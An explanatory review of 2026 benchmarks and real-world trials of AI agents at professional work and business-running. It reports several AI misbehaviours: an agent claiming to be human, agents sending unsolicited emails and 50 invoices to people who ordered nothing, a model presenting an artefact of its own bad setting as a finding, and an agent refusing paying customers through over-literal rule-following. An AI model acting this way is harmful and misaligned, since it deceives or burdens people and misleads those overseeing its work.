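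Opus 5.5's errors, however, tend to come in clusters. If they were independent, more than 99% of its attempts would meet at least 90% of the requirements, but only 62.4% of its healthcare attempts and 58.3% of its finance attempts did. This can happen because some tasks are harder than others and because one early mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. Finley and colleagues describe agents that carried a wrong input through an otherwise consistent analysis.

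Some requirements also matter more than others. In the investment fund task, an agent might spot the wrong share price but recommend releasing the reports once someone confirms how the price was quoted, rather than once someone corrects it. That agent can meet 19 of the 20 criteria, or 95%, and the client could still receive a report that is wrong by more than $25 million.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) introduced in June, shows the same contrast between partial and full success. Experts in 55 fields contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. Programs check the results, so the researchers rejected tasks without a measurable outcome. For example, they would reject designing a game with monsters but accept reproducing an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original.

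Across the common combinations of model and harness, the average full pass rate on the hardest tier was below 1%. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed less than 10% of the tasks in that tier and less than half of those in the easiest one. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fully completed 45.9% of the 122 public tasks in a later version and scored 77.4% with partial credit. Snorkel AI doesn't separate those results by tier, so they can't be compared with the hardest-tier average.

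| Benchmark | Who or what judges the work | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Three people | A client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the professional's work | 21.25% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| GDPval | Experts | As good as or better than a professional's work | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| DAYJOB | An AI model | Every criterion met | 24.7% in healthcare, 23.9% in finance (Claude Opus 5.5) |
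| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Programs | Task fully completed | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | Epoch AI | Share of requirements met | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

### Why the scores differ so much

The pass rule alone can more than double a model's score. For the same healthcare work, Opus 5.5 scores 24.7% if an attempt must meet every criterion, 37.8% if it may miss one, and 62.4% if it need only meet 90% of them.

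The rule doesn't explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because people compare whole pieces of work in both. One likely reason for the gap is that the two involve different kinds of work. GDPval mostly calls for research and writing, usually delivered as text or office documents. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index mostly call for pictures, video, sound or 3D models, which current AI models handle less well. According to Brand and Burnham, the early agents also worked on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop and some other standard design programs.

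Visual work also gives agents more ways to hand in something that only looks finished. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface detail. Anyone judging the work has to open the 3D file to see this.

The freelance projects also took people longer, 29 hours on average compared with seven for GDPval, and Brand and Burnham thought this was part of the explanation. But when the Center for AI Safety later grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals, the models' success rates didn't fall as the time increased. Models take minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

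Scores also depend on how much the instructions explain. OpenAI found that GPT-5 did worse on GDPval tasks when the instructions left out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. DAYJOB's short requests leave out most of this, so it partly measures whether a model can work out what the job is. Scores also vary with the harness. On MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

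Benchmarks also differ in which occupations they cover. GDPval started from the industries that contribute most to the US economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object that the value of AI is concentrated in a few fields, so a benchmark for the best models should focus on those. Their 206 tasks cover areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and law, and leave out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for deciding which expensive model to buy, but less useful for finding out how much of people's work AI can do.

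Even a competent person would probably score below 100% on these tests. On the Remote Labor Index, a second freelancer of equal skill would sometimes do worse work than the first. A doctor or an accountant would presumably miss one of DAYJOB's 50 or so criteria now and then, and Epoch's employees probably have to revise their drafts sometimes.

### Is judgement the missing ability?

In Epoch's tests, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at open-ended work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Choosing a bad setting is an ordinary mistake, but a careful researcher who saw so many blanks would have suspected a problem with the experiment before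 drawing conclusions about the models.

Judgement here means noticing what matters, and whether a result is good enough, without being given a rule. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, found similar gaps when he tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch. One challenge in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) was to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, which had 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked for something fun that would teach people about poetry instead of punishing them.

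The model built a website covering all 35 major works on Auden's list, and Mollick found no major errors in it. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. After Mollick complained, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also confidently explained the rhythm of poems without taking into account what Auden had written about them. Mollick had to point out each problem, which the model then fixed within minutes.

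This is one person's experience with one model, and a human designer might also have needed a few rounds of comments. Fable also did well at a task that seems to require a lot of judgement. When Mollick asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and chose a service to alert equipment sellers to planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped the experiment before the model could try to run the business.

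#### Missing context

Some of these failures may come from missing information. An employee knows who will read a report and what the boss disliked about the last one, while a model in these tests usually gets a single message. DAYJOB's instructions tell agents not to ask for clarification. When agents can ask, they can often tell what they are missing. On HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents notice gaps in their information and ask suitable questions, Scale Labs lists Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%.

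But missing context can't explain the blank answers, because Astra had everything it needed to find the cause. DAYJOB's reviewers also checked that the files contained enough information to complete each task. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, and the model still crammed too much into a chart. Mollick had also asked for something fun at the start.

#### A separate ability

The published scores don't show any model whose judgement is much better than its other skills would predict. If judgement were a separate ability, some models should stand out in this way. The three leaders on the Remote Labor Index, which consists largely of visual work, are Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. They finished in the same order in both halves of DAYJOB, which consists largely of work with medical and financial documents. Across 23 configurations, the rank correlation between DAYJOB's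 healthcare and finance scores was 0.82. A general factor would produce this pattern, and so would steady improvement from one generation of models to the next.

These benchmarks can't settle the question because they measure judgement together with skill at spreadsheets, design and everything else a job requires. A model with excellent judgement but poor drawing skills would fail to produce an acceptable floor plan.

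Models seem to have more judgement than they use. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and that results improved when a second agent acted as a critic, reviewing the work as a demanding client would. If the critic runs on a similar model, the first agent could presumably have recognised many of the same faults had it looked for them. Critics still miss some problems. Fable had critic agents go over every word of the Auden website, but Mollick was the one who noticed that the first version was dull.

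The Center's AI judge had a related weakness. It ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90), but it passed two to three times as much of the newest models' work as they did. It could not reliably judge whether work was good enough for a client, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to decide for itself when a job is finished.

#### Lack of practice

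The third possibility is that models have had little training in judging quality, because programs can't easily check whether a website is joyless or a chart is too crowded. This would explain why the models in Epoch's tests were better at programming than at design. It would also explain why a model can quickly fix a problem once someone points it out, since it has the skills but hasn't learned when to apply them.

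Lack of practice seems the best explanation so far, but judgement could still be a single ability that improves with practice. To test this, researchers could train a model to recognise bad charts, then check whether it also became better at spotting faulty experiments. If it did, the model would have learned something general. If every field needed its own training, "judgement" would be a name for many separate standards, much like the tacit knowledge that Sternberg studied.

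### Fast progress and work already handed over

Whatever models still lack, their scores have risen quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index is more than eight times what it was in October 2025. On DAYJOB, Claude Opus 5 passed 8.4% of healthcare attempts and 11.3% of finance attempts, while its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% and 23.9%. OpenAI's scores rose from 1.6% and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 11.6% and 21.5% for GPT-6 Astra. All four models were on DAYJOB's first leaderboard, so their developers probably hadn't trained them on its tasks.

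Epoch removed a basic charting task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that part of their job. Removing such tasks lowers the average score. If Epoch keeps doing this, its test will always consist of work that models can't yet do, and the scores will understate how much work models have taken over.

An AI that succeeds 21% of the time may still not save a client money. In an invented example, a freelancer charges $200 for a project, an AI attempt costs $50, and checking it costs $20. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer. Trying the AI first then costs an average of $70 + 0.79 × $200, or $228, which is more than the freelancer's fee. It saves money only if the AI's chance of success is above 35%.

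Clients can choose which jobs to give AI, though. If they know that it usually succeeds at separating vocals from a recording and usually fails at floor plans, they can save money straight away by using it only for the recordings. The benchmarks also count a flawed draft as a failure, but a client can pay someone to repair it.

People in the freelance market already seem to be combining AI with human work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. AI doesn't seem to be simply replacing freelancers, but the study doesn't show that AI made the projects bigger, because clients with large budgets may be more likely to ask for it.

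Brand and Burnham expect that even models with very high scores on benchmarks like these would change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time on the work itself and more on planning, delegating and checking. One reason is that the benchmarks leave out working back and forth with other people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, and in GDPval the model gets one set of instructions and produces one set of files.

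## Can models cope with long projects, new experience and other people?

An agent has finished a freelance project once it hands in the files. An agent running a shop has to deal with stock left over from last month, another call from the supplier who sent faulty goods, and customers who change their minds. Exams and most tests based on single work assignments leave out these demands.

### Mistakes that add up

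Suppose a project has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent will succeed on only about 37% of such projects (0.99^100). With 1,000 steps, it will almost never succeed. People make mistakes too, but they complete projects that last for years because they notice and fix many of their mistakes.

If the agent notices and repairs a share q of its mistakes, its chance of getting through n steps is

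(1 − 0.01(1 − q))ⁿ

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes can take on projects ten times as long as one that repairs none, with the same chance of success. Most exams measure how often a model makes mistakes but not how often it repairs them, so two models with the same exam score could perform very differently on a long project.

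### Simulated companies

In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models ¥100,000 each and a simulated year to run up to four online shops. The models haggled with suppliers, bought stock, set prices and shipped orders. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, finishing with an average of ¥1.43 million over five runs. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, two of them on day 17, before any money from sales had arrived.

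The agents were bad at noticing when they were buying from a supplier that cheats. About a quarter of the suppliers cheat, for example by sending defective goods, and the agent has to work out for itself which supplier a bad batch came from. In 943 of the 1,141 deals that agents made with cheating suppliers, the agent bought the same item from the same supplier at least twice.

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Research takes weeks to produce results, competitors catch up and customers' tastes change. The agent has to infer how satisfied its customers are from cancellations, support requests and social media.

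Only three of the 16 models finished above $1 million in their best of three runs. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, around day 190. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through a run, but the only run it completed ended with $33,000.

A simple program that kept its prices fixed and used no language model made $15.8 million, more than any of the agents. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers tried many versions of the program in the simulation and reported the best one, while the agents had to learn how the market worked as they went along. But the program's success shows that a simple, steady plan could make money in this market, so the market alone doesn't explain why some agents went bankrupt.

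### Real shops

AI agents have also run businesses with real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that a version of Claude ran in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. The shop lost money in its first phase. The agent claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on real businesses, worked with Anthropic on the shop. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company judged that its agents handled smaller tasks well but were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". By the end of 2025, the best newer models could run the vending machines at a profit, according to technews' *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026), which summarizes a post by Andon Labs.

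In April 2026 Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both of which have to pay rent and wages. Both were still losing money in September. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in its first month or so the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up. The café's agent, which runs on Google's Gemini, arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and tinned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu.

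Agents that had to find their own customers did worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model spent 24 hours trying to expand an existing phone app. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, and the app brought in no new revenue. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company then gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. None of them earned anything from a customer. Most of the agents chose to sleep for more than half the time, one of them for over 40 hours in a row.

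#### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In the most recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the newest models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) each started five businesses. The models had to come up with the ideas themselves and sell to real customers. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and a way to take payments (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

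All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it hardly traded. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and applied the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs says Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. A ranking by three-day profit favours this kind of caution, so it is a poor guide to which model would manage best.

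Fable sold same-day funeral programmes and reports that builders need for permits, among other things. Only 1.7% of the clicks on its advertisements led to a purchase, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for shops run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $940 more. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, that would have covered nearly all of the $1,013 that Fable's five businesses lost. But 4% is a high standard for a website that is three days old and has no reviews.

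### Why do simulated companies make more money?

GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model that sold nothing, leads Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, ending a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of $15,515. One reason for the contrast is that simulations supply customers. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a formula determines how many people buy a product at a given price. Real people can ignore a new website, and the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial attracted 11 genuine visitors in total. The real vending machines that made a profit stood where customers walked past every day. Finding customers therefore seems to be a large part of what the simulations leave out.

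The simulated companies also had much more time. In *E-Commerce Bench*, no shop received any cash from sales before day 15, so even GPT-5.6 Sol would have had none if the simulation had stopped after 77 hours. When Chen and colleagues shortened their simulation to 50 days, none of the models finished with more money than it started with. So the losses in the 77-hour trial don't show that the same businesses would have failed over a year. The café's losses are more worrying because some of them came from pointless orders.

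#### What would a human newcomer have earned?

None of these reports of real trials includes a person starting a similar business under the same rules, so nobody knows how a human newcomer would have done. Most people would probably also lose money in their first 77 hours, since they would have to build a website and pay for advertising before anyone had heard of them. If someone worked 30 of those hours and valued their time at $15 an hour, their labour alone would cost $450, more than any of the three models lost on average.

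The models' losses also exclude the cost of running them, because Andon Labs did not publish what it spent on computing. That cost can be large. In the trial with seven models, the agents spent about $360 of their own money, while running them cost about $2,800.

According to technews, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline in the original Vending-Bench simulation in May 2025. Nearly a year later, newer models were losing money on a real café. Beating a person in the simulation was evidently not enough to make a real business profitable, though a person might also have lost money on the café. A fairer test would give beginners and agents the same money and rules and let both continue for several months.

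### Notes and lasting change

A café manager who orders too many gloves in April should have learned from the mistake by May. The café's agent had trouble learning this way because of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The window holds the agent's instructions, recent messages and the results of its actions. When it fills up, the harness has to remove or shorten something. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told reporters that once an order had dropped out of the window, the agent completely forgot making it.

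An agent can get around this by writing notes to a file and reading them later. The alternative is to change the model itself by training it further. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describe both kinds of learning with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's internal numbers, s is everything the harness keeps outside the model, such as notes, and e is the agent's latest experience. U is the procedure that updates θ and s. If only s changes, the agent has better notes but the same model. Changing θ changes the model itself, which may then act differently even without its notes.

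Notes work well for facts, such as how many gloves are in the cupboard, and for procedures the agent can write down, but less well for tacit knowledge. They help only if the agent records the right thing and reads it at the right moment. A model trained on new material doesn't have to look it up, but the training can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989.

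#### Do agents learn to pay less?

*E-Commerce Bench* keeps the models fixed and lets each agent store up to 20 notes. One of its measures checks whether an agent gets better at buying by comparing the order of the prices it paid with random orders of the same prices. Suppose one agent buys the same item three times and pays ¥50, then ¥46, then ¥42, while another pays ¥42, then ¥46, then ¥50. Their average price is the same, but only the first agent's purchases look like learning.

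Sixteen of the 18 models did no better than random on this measure, and most did clearly worse. The exceptions were Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which comes from the same team at Alibaba as the benchmark. The agents used their notes in only 2.1% of their actions. They may have forgotten the earlier prices or failed to use what they remembered, but the experiment can't show which.

### Learning across connected assignments

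The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests whether agents can build on earlier work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five connected assignments. In one task, a chip company uses an old version of a processor design. The agent must first work out which later bug fixes affect the company's chips. It must then diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the old design, check the chip's security and write a notice for customers. Each later assignment draws on findings or tests from earlier ones.

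An agent must pass each level before starting the next, and any level it doesn't reach counts as failed. To pass, it must meet every item on a checklist, with about 27 items on average. The agent can carry notes and saved procedures from one task to the next, but the model doesn't change.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of the 17 combinations of model and harness, passing 42.2% of levels with one attempt at each. In a second run, agents that failed a level learned which part of the checklist they had failed and could submit a revised version. Opus 5 then passed 47.7%.

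| Claude Opus 5 | One attempt | Feedback and one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first level | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Passed the first three levels | 37.5% | 39.2% |
| Passed all five levels | 20.0% | 23.3% |

If Opus 5 had passed every level as often as it passed the first, independently each time, it would have completed about 31% of the tasks with one attempt at each level (0.792^5). It completed 20%. The later levels are harder to pass, with the average checklist growing from about 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth, so the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that experience didn't help.

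Across the agents, however, the typical chance of passing the next level rose from 50% after the first level to 75% after the fourth. This could happen without any learning. Suppose an agent passes 90% of levels in the easy half of its tasks and 30% in the hard half. It passes the first level in 60% of the tasks. Three quarters of the tasks that remain are easy, so its pass rate at the second level is 75%.

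To measure learning, researchers would have to run the same agents again with their notes erased before each task. Zhao and colleagues point this out but don't report such a comparison. Their results therefore show that agents often fail at long chains of connected work, but not how much the agents gained from experience.

The harness made a large difference. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With feedback, they passed an average of 28% of the levels in Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw. Better ways of keeping and using notes may explain part of this gap, although the harnesses also differ in other ways. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed fewer levels than Gemini 3.7 Flash, with or without feedback.

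The latest models have had more success in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar rules faster than most people. This may be because the *Continual Learning Exam* tested older models, and because a game gives quick, consistent feedback about a small set of rules. At work, an agent has to decide which of thousands of details will matter next month. A model could learn very well within one session but still choose poorly what to write down for the next.

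### Medical advice

Working with people poses a different difficulty because they often don't know what information a model needs. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden, severe headache, then said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used their normal methods at home, such as a search engine.

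When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for people using them.

The models had the same medical knowledge whether or not a person was involved. The descriptions contained all the important details, as an exam question does, but participants often left some out when they talked to the model. The models sometimes offered right and wrong suggestions together, and participants didn't always choose the right one. A good doctor would ask about the missing symptoms and make clear which possibility was urgent.

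All three models are old, and later ones may be better at asking questions. The participants were also acting out a description instead of reporting their own pain, which may have made them less careful. Still, the study shows that testing a model alone can be a very poor way to predict what people will achieve with it.

### Persuasion

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

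These results are less contradictory than they look, partly because the tasks differ. Someone giving medical advice has to find out what the other person knows, while someone arguing for a charity can say a great deal without learning much about the listener. The comparisons also differ. Bean and colleagues compared people using a model with the model alone and with people using their usual sources, but not with people talking to a doctor, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts. A model could be more persuasive than an expert and still lose much of its medical accuracy when it has to rely on a patient's account.

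Selling also takes more than persuading someone in a conversation. The participants in a persuasion study have agreed to take part, but a new business first has to get people's attention. Some of the agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial tried to do this by sending strangers unsolicited emails and invoices. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of job seekers and advertised a CV-writing service to them, and one recipient complained of getting about three messages a day. Qwen 3.8 sent 50 invoices, for $12,350 in total, to people who had ordered nothing. In its written reasoning, it had considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate way to sell. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices.

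#### Is there a single social ability?

The medical and persuasion studies can't show whether models have one social ability or several. They tested different models, so improvements from one model to the next may explain part of the difference in results. Testing one model on both skills wouldn't settle the question, because abilities can correlate across a group of models even when each model is much better at some skills than others.

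*E-Commerce Bench* measures how well each model bargains and how much of its spending goes to cheats. Across the 18 models, the better bargainers also tended to be better at avoiding cheats, with a rank correlation of about 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7 came first in both. GPT-5.6 Sol was seventh at bargaining and only 16th at avoiding cheats, but it still made the most money.

The two skills are therefore related but far from identical, much as tests of emotional intelligence in people overlap with other mental tests. General capability could explain the relationship, even if models have no special social ability. The suppliers also followed fixed rules, and a language model only put their decisions into words, so bargaining with them may not require much understanding of people.

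A better test would have the same group of models advise patients, raise donations and settle disputes, with real people assigned to them at random. If the models best at one task were also best at the others, even among models with similar scores in mathematics and programming, that would be evidence of a social ability separate from general capability.
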